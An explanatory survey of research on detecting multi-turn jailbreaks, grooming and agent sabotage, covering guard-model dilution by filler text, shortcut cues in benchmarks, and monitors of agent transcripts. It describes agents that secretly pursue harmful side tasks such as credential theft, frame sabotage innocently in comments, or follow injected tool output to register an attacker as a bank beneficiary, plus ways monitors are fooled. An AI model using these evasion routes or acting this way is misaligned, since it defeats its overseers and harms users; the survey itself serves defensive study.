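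- Compliance measures whether the chatbot's refusals have become rarer over recent turns.

The simplest version of the detector scales each signal to run from 0 to 1 and adds them:

score = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × accumulation + 0.20 × compliance

A session with values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 scores 0.325. All three signals are indirect. Drift, for example, rises when someone moves from a recipe to a tax question. The compliance signal finds refusals by matching phrases, a method that agreed with Llama Guard 3 on only 11.5% of 200 extracts.

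### Equal length does not remove every cue

The researchers' benchmark has 600 harmful sessions and 600 harmless twins, matched for topic and length. In the harmful sessions, the user splits a forbidden request into fragments, wears down the chatbot's refusals, or collects scattered details about a person. The simple score had an overall AUROC of only 0.598. Its AUROC was 0.985 for split requests and 1.000 for worn-down refusals, but 0.159 for collected details, where the harmless twins contain more names.

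Mishra and colleagues also trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, which takes the three signals and several other measurements from each turn in order. They penalised it during training for encoding the turn number, so that it could not rely on length. Its AUROC was 0.993, but this fell to 0.829 when GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the sessions, which a program had built from templates. For fragments it fell from 0.959 to 0.417, which is worse than guessing. Matching the sessions on length and topic had not removed the cues in the templates' wording. Another version, also penalised for encoding the type of attack, scored 0.919 both before and after paraphrasing.

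CRA-Net did badly on types of attack absent from its training data. After adding two more types to the benchmark, the researchers trained it on four of the five types and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each type. The AUROC averaged 0.628 and was below 0.5 for fragments and for collected details. This detector might therefore score a user who spreads a request in an unfamiliar way as safer than a harmless user.

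The next table adds the researchers' own detectors to the results on the length-matched set of human-written CoSafe attacks and harmless ShareGPT chats.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.997 |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.695 |
| Drift alone | 0.616 |
| Simple score | 0.063 |

Llama Guard 3 had scored 0.996 on the artificial sessions, so a high score there doesn't guarantee a high score on attacks that people write. CRA-Net was trained only on artificial sessions, and Mishra and colleagues take its score of 0.919 as evidence that it learned general signs of escalation.

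The simple score in the last row of the table has an AUROC of 0.063, which means it was almost always higher for the harmless chat than for the attack. Reversing it would give 0.937, which beats CRA-Net, but the reversed score would treat a chat as more dangerous the less the chatbot had disclosed. If a rule this implausible can separate the two sources, CRA-Net may also have separated them by something other than harm. In a similar test, Mishra and colleagues attributed the reversal to drift, since ordinary chats cover more topics. But drift alone was slightly better than chance here, so accumulation is a more likely cause.

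CRA-Net's ranking carried over to the human-written attacks much better than its threshold did. At a threshold chosen to catch 90% of the artificial attacks, it caught only 20.7% of the human-written ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. A threshold low enough to catch 90% of the human-written attacks would also flag 16.2% of the harmless chats. Another version was even more sensitive to the threshold. In a separate test, it flagged all 1,000 ShareGPT chats at a threshold of 0.476 and none at 0.492.

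### Encoding turns separately, then comparing them

Qwen3Guard processes a conversation as one long text, which takes a lot of computation when the conversation is long. A standard transformer, the type of neural network behind these guards, compares every token with every other. A conversation of 24 turns with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens and requires about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by first encoding each turn separately, which takes about 1.6 million comparisons per layer. A second, smaller network then compares summaries of the turns and can also draw on individual tokens.

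They tested the detector on 14,038 conversations, 5,856 of them jailbreaks.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 95.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 91.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full conversation, majority of three verdicts | 37.0% | 89.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 88.5% | 3.4% |

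The hierarchical detector's F1 was 0.9394. The paper reports an F1 of 0.8691 for Claude Opus 4.7, but the recall and precision in the table imply 0.840, so the detector's lead is about 0.10 instead of 0.07.

The two Llama rows suggest that access to more of the conversation isn't enough. The same model caught almost the same share of jailbreaks from the full conversation as from the last four turns, although the prompts also differed. How a detector combines the turns matters more in these results. When Hu and colleagues replaced the second network with a plain average of the turns, recall fell from 92.1% to 75.6% and false alarms rose from 2.8% to 4.6%.

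The comparison with the Claude models favours the hierarchical detector, which was trained on 98,626 labelled conversations. Four collections of ordinary chats supply 81% of the harmless test conversations and some of the harmless training chats, but none of the jailbreaks. About 55% of the test jailbreaks are artificial. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that shared opening or closing turns with the training data, but the detector could still recognise a collection's general style. To discourage shortcuts, they also included artificial harmless chats, some very long, that resemble attacks. Separate false-alarm rates for these chats would show whether that worked, but the paper gives only the overall rate.

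Hu and colleagues also found that late user turns influenced the verdict much more in jailbreaks than in harmless chats, up to 16 times as much at turn 21. They interpret this as a learned sensitivity to escalation. It could also be a shortcut based on position, because several of their artificial attacks put the harmful message late by design. Length may explain part of the difference too. The largest harmless collection has no conversation longer than 14 turns, so none of its chats reach turn 21.

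Even this detector doesn't cover all of a long conversation. It keeps only the latest 24 turns and at most 256 tokens of each, while the test conversations have up to 102 turns.

### How filler dilutes harm

Even guard models that process the full text can miss a harmful passage surrounded by harmless ones. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) measured this effect by placing labelled texts from 17 safety benchmarks inside neutral Wikipedia passages, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. It tested 13 guard models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, for a total of 15 versions.

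The guards' average recall fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest, while the share of harmless texts they correctly passed hardly changed. The table lists recall for six of the guards.

| Guard | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
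| Llama Guard 3 | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

A test at 256 words would not predict how these detectors differ on longer texts. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard caught almost the same share of harmful texts at 256 words, but at 4,096 words Qwen3Guard still caught 80% and WildGuard only 14%. Part of WildGuard's decline occurred because it gave no usable verdict on 40% of the texts at that length. ShieldGemma called every text safe.

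Chen and colleagues repeated the test on six guards, using filler from real chatbot conversations instead of Wikipedia articles. Recall fell from 69% to 27%.

Detectors might miss harm in long texts because of the length itself or because the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of the text. To separate these explanations, the researchers filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage, so its share did not shrink as the text grew. Recall then fell by only 18 percentage points, from 85% to 68%, compared with 51 points when the filler was harmless. The smaller share therefore seems to cause most of the loss. The test may somewhat exaggerate this effect, because a detector that misses one copy can still catch another.

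### From attention to verdict

A guard's attention weights determine how much each token contributes to its verdict, and they add up to 1. If each token in a harmful 100-token passage gets ten times the weight of a filler token, the passage has 87% of the total weight (1,000/1,156) when there are 156 filler tokens, and 3% (1,000/33,668) when there are 32,668.

Chen and colleagues measured the actual attention weights in six guard models. The harmful passage's share of attention fell by a factor of 3 to 5 between the shortest and longest texts. The models' internal score for "unsafe" also fell relative to the score for "safe", and more verdicts changed to "safe". When copies of the harmful passage filled the text, its share of attention did not fall and the gap between the two scores mostly remained.

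These three changes could occur together without one causing the next, so the researchers also restricted what the verdict could depend on. On texts of 8,192 words or more, the six guards caught 48% of the harmful cases without this restriction. They caught 70% when the verdict could depend only on the harmful passage, and still flagged 24% when it could depend only on an equal amount of filler. Some of the correct verdicts may therefore have depended little on the passage, though information from the passage may also have reached the filler tokens in earlier layers.

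A second intervention increased attention to the harmful passage in the 5% of attention heads that were best at picking it out. An eightfold increase raised recall by 6.4 points, while the same change in randomly chosen heads did not help. Attention to the passage therefore affects the verdict, but increasing it in these heads recovers only a small part of the lost recall.

The guards caught more harmful prompts when the same passage came at the beginning or end of the text than in the middle. The gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384 words. In chatbots' replies, the passage was easiest to detect at the very beginning.

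The topic of the filler had a smaller effect. Recall was about 2 to 4 points higher when the Wikipedia passages covered a related topic. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guard sensitive to risk. If so, the guards respond partly to the subject of harmless text, and would also be more likely to flag harmless conversations on sensitive subjects.

### Splitting the text again

The simplest fix for dilution is to split the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, check each one separately, and flag the whole text if the guard flags any piece. Chen and colleagues chose the piece size for each guard and text length. Splitting the text raised the average F1 of six guards from 65% to 82%, but it also raised the false alarm rate from 17% to 29%.

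As with the segments of a grooming chat, each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless 256-word pieces and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 72% of harmless texts of 32,768 words, which contain 128 such pieces. The test probably underestimates this problem, because the researchers had removed any Wikipedia passage that a set of guard models flagged, while real conversations aren't filtered this way.

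Another fix sharpens the most selective attention heads, so that their highest-weighted tokens get even more weight. It raised F1 to 76% with almost no loss of precision, and it needs much less computation than checking every piece.

Dilution can also affect activation probes. The simple probe described at the start averages its score over all tokens. Suppose that each of 100 harmful tokens scores 4 and every other token scores −0.1. In a text of 200 tokens the average is 1.95, but in a text of 10,000 it is −0.06. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that existing probe designs had trouble moving from short inputs to long ones. They had more success with a design that uses the highest scores instead of an average, although the probes also needed varied training data to work well more generally. However, He and colleagues found that relying on the highest scores can cause a long,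 harmless exchange to be flagged because of a single alarming word.

Splitting the text works in LongGuard's tests because each harmful passage is harmful on its own. It does not help when a user divides a request into fragments that each look safe, because the guard may then check the fragments separately. To catch both kinds of attack, an operator would have to check both the separate pieces and the full text, and would get false alarms from both checks.

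### Which of the new cues an adversary can change

A detector that reads the whole conversation depends less on the wording of any single message, but it can still rely on shallow cues, as CRA-Net does with the wording of templates. Length, position and topic drift also become possible cues.

A chatbot user can easily change all three. Pasting in a long document takes seconds, and the chatbot may still find the request in it. Staying on one topic takes no extra effort if the harmful request belongs to that topic. The user can also largely choose the order of the questions, unless each question depends on the previous answer.

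An adult who is grooming a child has less freedom to shape the conversation, because a child would probably not read thousands of words of filler and the adult usually has to build some trust before making a request. But several weeks of ordinary chat dilute the harmful messages without any special effort. This dilution might affect a detector with a 50-message window less, because older messages drop out, but the detector also loses whatever those messages revealed. If an adult asks whether a child's parents are at home and requests a photograph 60 messages later, no window contains both messages.

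## Do monitors of agent transcripts have the same weakness?

An agent transcript can be as long as a grooming chat, but it also includes tool calls and their results, which record what the agent did and not just what it wrote. A monitor usually receives the user's instruction too, so it can compare what the agent did with what the user wanted. It can also trace where a file, command or idea came from.

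*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a banking agent to apply for a loan and check the fees. The fee lookup returns text containing a fake policy notice, and the agent then registers an attacker's address as a beneficiary. Registering a beneficiary is a routine banking action, but it is harmful here because the user never asked for it and the instruction came from a tool's output.

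### The agent's account of its work

An agent can call that registration a compliance requirement in its chain of thought or in a comment, but the attacker still becomes a beneficiary. The description is therefore a much easier cue to change than the action. A description can also mislead without being a lie, as in the example, where the agent believed the notice.

An agent's stated reasoning can strongly affect a model judge's verdict. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that rewriting this reasoning, while leaving the agents' actions and their results unchanged, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90% across 800 transcripts of web tasks. The judges were assessing how well agents had done their tasks, so a false positive meant giving an agent credit it didn't deserve.

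Monitors that ignore an agent's reasoning can also miss scheming. The monitors in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) normally receive only actions, because the reasoning may be missing or unfaithful. Giving them the reasoning improved detection when an agent revealed a hidden task there and left no evidence of it in its tool calls. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) want developers to report how well monitors do with actions alone, with reasoning alone and with both. They also cite reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that the reasoning of the companies' newest models is harder to monitor, so reading it may be becoming less useful.

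### Cues in the test transcripts

Agents' actions also have surface features. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) looked for them in several public test sets. In LinuxArena, where agents work in live software environments and some carry out sabotage, the attacks had shorter shell commands than honest work, and average command length alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.910.

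In a second set, derived from the AgentDojo benchmark, a rule that memorised whether each tool usually appeared in safe or unsafe steps reached an F1 of 0.901. Its F1 fell to 0.495 on an area of work it had not been trained on. Only 17.3% of the steps use a tool that also appears in another area, so for most steps the rule had no record of the tool.

These results show that the cues were available, but they don't show whether monitors used them. LinuxArena's monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.6, evidently did more than measure command length. Among transcripts with roughly similar command lengths, its AUROC was 0.896, compared with 0.607 for command length alone.

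Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested directly whether guards rely on shallow cues in AgentDojo. The benchmark wraps injected text in a tag, which appears in all 352 unsafe steps and in 321 of the 868 safe ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted to act as a guard, blocked 74% of the safe steps with the tag and 0.4% of those without it. The researchers edited 64 steps with the tag, half of them safe, in several ways. One edit renamed the tag to label the text explicitly as untrusted and external, and another replaced the tools' names with meaningless codes. A control edit changed only the spacing of the data. The guards scored every version three times. The table shows the change in the share of steps blocked, in percentage points.

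| Edit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Tag renamed | −8.3 | 0.0 |
| Tool names replaced | +11.5 | +1.0 |
| Spacing changed (control) | −1.6 | +1.0 |

Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so the edits changed only its false alarms. Among safe steps, renaming the tag lowered the blocking rate by 17 points and replacing the tool names raised it by 23. Neither edit is entirely superficial, because the new tag gives more information about where the text came from and a tool with a meaningless name may deserve suspicion.

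Luna had also blocked safe steps more often when they carried the tag, by 10 points, but renaming the tag had no effect on Luna. Steps with the tag differ from steps without it in many ways, including the injected text itself, so such a gap is weak evidence that a monitor relies on the tag's wording.

Alarming vocabulary also misleads monitors of agent transcripts. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had Llama 3.3 70B write 12,536 transcripts, including 1,500 harmless ones that look like attacks. Suspicious keywords appear in 97.3% of these look-alikes and in 71.0% of the real attacks, so a monitor that counted keywords would rank many harmless transcripts above real attacks. A simple classifier trained on surface features found 88.0% of the attacks in which the agent helped the attacker to the end. It found only 8.2% of those in which the agent recovered after one or two harmful steps, and 23.1% of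 those in which it carried out a single harmful step later on.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain also had Llama check the quality of the finished transcripts. It approved 89.6% of the ordinary harmless ones but only 6 of the 1,500 look-alikes, although every step in both groups is harmless. Its stated reason for rejecting look-alikes was typically that the suspicious content should be labeled malicious. Llama was checking labels and also rejected most of the real attacks, often as unrealistic, so its rejection rate isn't a false-alarm rate. But the contrast between the two harmless groups is hard to explain without the suspicious wording.

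### Four ways to miss an attack

*Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder et al., 2026) studied why a monitor misses attacks by a more capable agent. Its 1,037 harmful transcripts come from MonitoringBench, in which Claude Opus 4.6 does an ordinary system-administration task while secretly pursuing a harmful one, such as stealing credentials. The benchmark's developers had refined these attacks against three monitors and deleted all the agent's reasoning from the transcripts.

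Ben-Levi and colleagues built a two-stage monitor on each of six cheap models, all weaker than the agent. An extractor reads the whole transcript and selects at least ten steps, then an evaluator reads only those steps and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 100. They set each monitor's threshold to flag 5% of 620 harmless transcripts. Claude Opus 5 then sorted 200 missed attacks per monitor into four kinds of failure. The last column gives the share of missed attacks that the same monitor caught once it received the hints described below.

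| Failure | What happened | Missed attacks | Caught with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete miss | The evaluator flagged no part of the attack | 621 | 24.0% |
| Partial detection | It flagged only some parts | 34 | 20.6% |
| False framing accepted | It described the harm but settled on an innocent explanation | 273 | 23.1% |
| Poorly calibrated score | It recognised the harm but scored it below the threshold | 272 | 31.6% |

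In 45% of the misses, the evaluator had identified the complete harmful effect and still let the transcript through, so better recognition of harm would not have helped. Deleting the agent's reasoning had not removed its framing, because an agent can also present its work as harmless in comments and function names. The evaluator already had instructions to judge what the data did, whatever the agent called it, and to doubt harmless framings by default.

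### Hints about origin, sensitivity and permission

The hints come mostly from ordinary programs that parse each command and work out its effects. The first kind traces provenance by linking related steps, such as when an agent writes a file, makes it executable much later and runs it later still. The second kind comes from security scanners, which flag sensitive actions such as handling credentials or changing a firewall. For the third kind, a language model reads the user's task and lists what the task permits, and a program compares every effect with that list. This model never receives the agent's account of its work, so the agent can't influence the list by misdescribing what it did.

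Hints raised AUROC for all six monitors, by up to 0.21 for the weakest and up to 0.07 for the more capable ones. Recall at a 5% false-positive rate rose for five of the six, by as much as 19 percentage points. The hints added only 16% to 19% to the text the monitors had to process. Ben-Levi and colleagues single out Qwen3.6-Flash's recall of 51.8%, which means it still missed nearly half of the attacks.

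Monitors also missed attacks after the extractor had found the harmful step. With hints, the share of attacks in which the extractor selected the true attack step rose from 65% to 91% for GLM-4.5-Air. For three of the other monitors, this share was above 90% even without hints, so the evaluator must have received the attack step in most of the attacks they missed. Replacing a weak evaluator with a stronger model gave 84% to 91% of the AUROC gain from replacing both stages, while replacing only the extractor gave at most 21%.

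Ben-Levi and colleagues also tried adding an explanation of how the agent might be deceiving the monitor. With sceptical wording, recall rose from 43% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini but fell from 18% to 14% for the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, which reached 31% with neutral wording. These tests used only 200 harmless transcripts, and because about ten of them determine the threshold, modest differences are unreliable. For example, removing the provenance graph raised recall for two monitors and lowered it for the third. The researchers conclude that no single kind of hint accounts for the improvement.

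In about 90% of the attacks with a labelled attack step, a hint identified that step. The paper does not report how often harmless transcripts received hints, so it is unclear how well the hints alone distinguish attacks from harmless transcripts. The scanners also depend on fixed patterns, and Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent familiar with the rules might avoid triggering them.

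### A check that nobody mentioned

The attacks in MonitoringBench are hard to spot, but language models also miss faults that a simple program can find. In the easiest of Xu's data leaks, described earlier, an assistant gives a blood group in place of an address. A 20-line program that checks whether the value fits the field had a balanced accuracy of 100%. Nine language models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%.

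Xu then added an instruction to check whether the stated value was the right kind for the field. The average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. The average on leaks that leave no trace in the text stayed at chance (50.3% before, 49.2% after), so the instruction had not improved the scores by giving away the answers.

This failure is almost the opposite of a shortcut, because the monitors didn't use a feature that was enough to answer the question. Xu attributes most of the gap to the missing instruction and little to capability, because the models could do the check once told to. This explanation is convincing for this fault, but the instruction named the exact fault in the test, and an operator would have to anticipate the fault to write such an instruction.

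Under the original prompt, the models also had to judge only whether the session was safe to release, and their answers were limited to 40 tokens, too few to reason first. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all far behind current models. A recent model that can reason before answering might detect a blood group in an address field without being told to look for it.

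### Running the request again

Xu tested the remedy described earlier on leaked values that look plausible, giving the monitor a second run with the other user's data changed. Other monitors received the user's true stored value instead of the second run, or the transcript alone. Xu tried each version with and without an explicit rule to block the reply if the values differed. The table gives average balanced accuracy.

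| Information | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| A second, executed run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the top right cell, the monitors had to imagine the second run. Their imagined value matched the real one only 1.2% of the time, whereas guessing among the four possible values would have matched 25% of the time. They usually repeated the value they had been shown.

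Monitors needed both the information and the rule. Many of those that received the correct value but no rule failed to make the comparison. The remedy was less reliable when the fault was a model changing its verdict to agree with the user. For that fault, a second run plus a rule averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%.

More runs help when a leaked value happens to repeat. If each run draws the other user's value at random from n possibilities, all k runs show the same value with probability n^(1−k), and the leak is then invisible. If the monitor makes no other errors,

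balanced accuracy = ½ [1 + (1 − n^(1−k))]

With four possible values, this gives 87.5% for two runs and 99.2% for four. Xu's monitors scored 88.4% and 99.3%.

The monitor still depends on comparing the right part of the reply. When it compared only the requested detail, it caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Comparing the whole reply raised the second figure to 90.4%, but the monitor then also flagged 75.7% of harmless replies, because language models vary their wording from run to run.

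Xu also embedded the exchange in agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, surrounded by tool calls and results. Even with a second run and the rule, two of the seven monitors, Mistral 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B, lost up to 39 points as the sessions grew, going from nearly perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on long ones. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The average falls smoothly with length, but none of the seven monitors follows that pattern, and their results on short sessions did not predict which two would fail. As with the guard models that lost recall when harmless text diluted the harm, an operator has to test each monitor at the session lengths at which it will be used.

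### Two judges and a biased benchmark

The first version of Xu's benchmark also had a shallow cue. Xu wrote a correct value and a leaked value by hand for each of 40 cases, intending that nobody could tell which was which from one transcript. Two leading language models checked the cases and approved all 40.

In 25 of the 28 pairs whose values could be ordered, the leaked value was the larger, later or higher-ranking one. If either value in a pair were equally likely to be the leaked one, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 100,000. A monitor could therefore beat chance by blocking large values.

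Xu rebuilt the benchmark so that the two values are chosen at random and a coin toss decides which is the user's, and three earlier findings no longer held. Monitors given the user's stored value had seemed to reach 90% without a rule, but they now reached 68.2%, because they had been using the size of the value instead of comparing the two values. One model that no method had seemed to help now reached 79%. Reasoning had appeared to make monitors worse, but that result reversed.

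The two judges had assessed whether each case looked plausible, and every case did. The bias existed only across cases, where counting could easily find it. Llama made a different mistake in reviewing the *AgentDrift* transcripts: it objected to content that only looked suspicious. In both studies, a language model's approval or rejection was a poor substitute for a mechanical check.

### Separating evidence from giveaway wording

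When a benchmark's wording gives away some answers, researchers can measure how much of a monitor's score depends on it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, did this for a new kind of monitoring tool. A natural language autoencoder pairs a model that describes a language model's internal activations in English with another that tries to reconstruct the activations from that description. Denamganaï tested whether the descriptions help a monitor tell true statements about a conversation from false ones.

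The monitor received one true account of a conversation and up to eight false ones, each made by changing one or two of the true account's claims. Its score is the share of false accounts it ranked below the true one, so guessing gives 0.5. The false accounts may share signs of editing that reveal which account is true.

Denamganaï therefore ran each monitor again with the same accounts but with evidence from a different conversation. Anything it scored above 0.5 in this second test came from the accounts alone. This score is the monitor's floor, and its gain is the share of the remaining distance that the right evidence covers:

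gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A monitor with a floor of 0.56 and a score of 0.615 has a gain of 0.055/0.44, or about 12%. A second control paraphrased the true account so that a monitor could no longer benefit from the original wording. The table gives results for descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations.

| Monitor and evidence | Score | Floor | Gain | Gain after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
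| Language model reading the transcript | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model reading the description | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Reconstruction model reading the description | 0.526 | 0.424 | 17.8% | 2.0% |

The paraphrase removes nearly all of the reconstruction model's gain from the description, which at first seems larger than the language model's. That gain evidently came from the wording of the true account, while the language model's small gain came from the claims. Another pair's reconstruction model scored 0.721 after the paraphrase, higher than any other monitor without the transcript, but its floor of 0.699 accounts for most of that score.

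This test can't catch a cue that lies in the evidence itself. In another experiment, monitors had to judge whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The hints that changed answers always pointed to wrong options, while the comparison hints pointed to the model's own answer, which was usually right. A monitor that could identify the correct answers could therefore score 0.82 on one set of questions without using any information about the model. Exchanging the evidence also exchanges the question, which removes this cue along with everything else, so the floor stays low even if the monitor relies on the cue. To control for this, Denamganaï also scored only the cases in which every hint was wrong.

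These conversations came from ordinary chatbot use, but researchers could run a similar test on agent transcripts by keeping an agent's description of its work and replacing its actions with another agent's. If the monitor's score hardly changed, it must have depended on the description.

### Compared with grooming detectors

Like grooming detectors, agent monitors have trouble with alarming words in harmless text, and their test data also contains differences between harmful and harmless examples that are unrelated to harm. Most grooming detectors train on such flawed data and can learn its cues. But many of the agent monitors described here are general-purpose language models that follow a prompt, so they would have to learn a quirk such as short commands in attacks from somewhere else. Such quirks can still mislead researchers about how good a monitor is.

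Test sets for agent monitors also use staged examples, but the staging is different. Grooming datasets contain conversations between real offenders and people posing as children, while agent test sets contain transcripts of agents that researchers told to misbehave. Ben-Levi and colleagues note that these staged attacks are limited by what current agents can do, so they probably understate what future agents will attempt. An agent that misbehaves without being told to may also act differently from one following instructions.

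The grooming studies have no close counterpart to accepting a false framing, since their detectors mostly output a score and don't weigh explanations. Permission is also a much bigger problem for agent monitors. An adult's sexual request to a child is abusive whatever anyone has agreed to, but deleting a database may be what the user asked for. The same command can be harmful in one task and harmless in another, so the monitor needs a reliable record of the task. At least one guard model, TS-Guard, takes context into account. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found 16 groups of steps with the same tool and arguments but different labels, and TS-Guard's average risk score for them was 0.92 in the harmful contexts and 0.41 in the harmless ones.

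However, an agent's operator can compare each effect of the agent's actions with the task and sometimes run the same request again, whereas a chat platform can't repeat an adult's conversation with a child to see what the adult would have done.

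## What deployed systems have shown

Researchers usually test monitors on collections with far more harmful conversations than a live service is likely to have. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million conversations, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of its flags that are correct is

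90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

Raising recall to 100% would increase the share of flags that are correct to only 1.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would increase it to 8.3%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

An operator who blocked every flagged conversation would block 111 harmless ones for each harmful one. Many operators therefore rank conversations by score and have people review those at the top. Suppose the reviewers have time for 500 of the 10,089 flagged conversations. A random 500 would include four or five harmful ones. If the 500 with the highest scores include 45, the reviewers find about ten times as many. They still never see the other 55 harmful conversations, because 45 rank too low and the monitor didn't flag 10.

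Ranking can also make evasion easier. An offender whose score is above the threshold for a flag can still escape review if reviewers run out of time before they reach the conversation, so removing a cue with a small effect on the score may be enough.

### How Roblox Sentinel scores a user

Users of the gaming platform Roblox send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day. A monitor that wrongly flagged one message in 100,000 would raise 61,000 false alarms a day. Sentinel, which Roblox has run since late 2024, instead looks for a pattern across a user's recent messages.

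Sentinel turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. It then compares the embedding with two sets of examples, one of harmless chat and one of messages from conversations in which moderators found clear evidence of child endangerment. InfoQ's *Roblox Open-Sources AI System to Detect Conversations Potentially Harmful to Kids* describes the score as the message's similarity to the harmful examples divided by its similarity to the harmless ones. Sentinel ignores messages that don't clearly resemble either set.

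It then calculates the skewness of the user's recent scores. For n scores x₁ to xₙ with average m and standard deviation s, the usual formula is

skewness = [(x₁ − m)³ + … + (xₙ − m)³] / (n × s³)

Cubing gives large deviations much more weight and keeps their sign. Skewness is therefore 0 when the scores spread evenly around the average, and positive when a few are far above the rest. The table gives some invented examples.

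| A user's recent scores | Average | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| Nine scores of 1, one of 5 | 1.40 | 2.67 |
| Ninety-nine scores of 1, one of 5 | 1.04 | 9.85 |
| Five scores of 1, five of 5 | 3.00 | 0 |
| One score of 1, nine of 5 | 4.60 | −2.67 |
| Nine scores of 1, one of 1.1 | 1.01 | 2.67 |

Roblox chose skewness because offenders often mix a few harmful messages with many harmless ones. In the first two rows, adding 90 harmless messages lowers the average but raises the skewness. Harmless filler greatly reduced the recall of the guard models that Chen and colleagues tested. Skewness, however, would still reflect a high score until the filler pushed the harmful message out of the recent ones.

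Skewness also doesn't rise just because someone writes a lot. Ten high scores out of 100 give the same skewness, 2.67, as one out of ten. But a single accidental match in a long chat gives a very high value, so the system needs another check to avoid flagging talkative users. Roblox states that one message isn't enough for a flag.

Skewness measures how far a user's highest scores stand out from that user's other scores, not how high they are. A user whose highest score is barely above the others can therefore have the same skewness as a user with a real outlier. Someone whose messages mostly resemble the harmful examples has a skewness of zero or less. Roblox seems to have allowed for such users, because strong overall resemblance to the harmful examples can also trigger a flag. Its announcement doesn't give the rule for combining overall resemblance with skewness.

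No statistic can help if harmful messages don't score high, for example because their wording differs from the stored examples. Embeddings probably handle synonyms better than word counts do, but the announcement reports no test on rewritten messages. Scores that stay moderately high throughout produce little skew. Sentinel also builds its profile from one user's recent messages, so harmful messages spread over several accounts or a long period leave less evidence in each profile.

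### What a count of reports leaves out

Sentinel avoids the main flaw of the research datasets because its harmful and harmless examples both come from Roblox's own chats. It therefore can't separate them by platform, and the harmful ones presumably involve few decoys. However, the harmless examples come only from users with long, trouble-free histories, so a newcomer's style may look less harmless than it is. Some matches are weak evidence. Roblox's example of a message that resembles the harmful set is a question about where the other person is from, which children also ask each other.

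In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped Roblox send about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that collects such reports. Roblox attributes 35% of the cases it detected to Sentinel, which found many of them before any user had complained. Analysts, typically former CIA or FBI agents and other experts, review what Sentinel flags.

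These figures are good evidence that Sentinel finds cases worth reporting, but they don't show how many it misses. 1,200 reports would mean a recall of 80% if there were 1,500 such cases on the platform, but only 2% if there were 60,000. The 35% is a share of detected cases, so it would rise if Roblox's other methods got worse.

Finding missed cases takes a lot of reviewing. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about a million randomly chosen conversations to find 100 harmful ones. Roblox updates the examples using its analysts' decisions, but a kind of grooming that Sentinel doesn't flag and users don't report is unlikely to enter the harmful set.

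Roblox has released Sentinel as open-source software. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, reports that version 2.0 is easier to install, shows reviewers what led to a flag, and lets platforms tune the system on their own labelled conversations. The explanations could help reviewers spot shallow cues, such as a harmless phrase that keeps causing false alarms. The evaluation tool can measure recall, but only on cases that a platform has already found.

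Another Roblox classifier detects both requests for personal information and disclosures of it. ROOST expects it to help against attempts to move a conversation to another service. An adult attempting this has to arrange the move somehow, which makes the signal harder to remove than a tone or a favourite word. Roblox reports that the second version raised F1 from 63% to 91% on an internal test and from 65% to 89% on a public one. This version also takes the surrounding chat into account, covers 189 languages instead of 17, and was improved using automated attacks that exposed weaknesses. The figures don't show how much each change contributed.

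### Thorn's labels for messages

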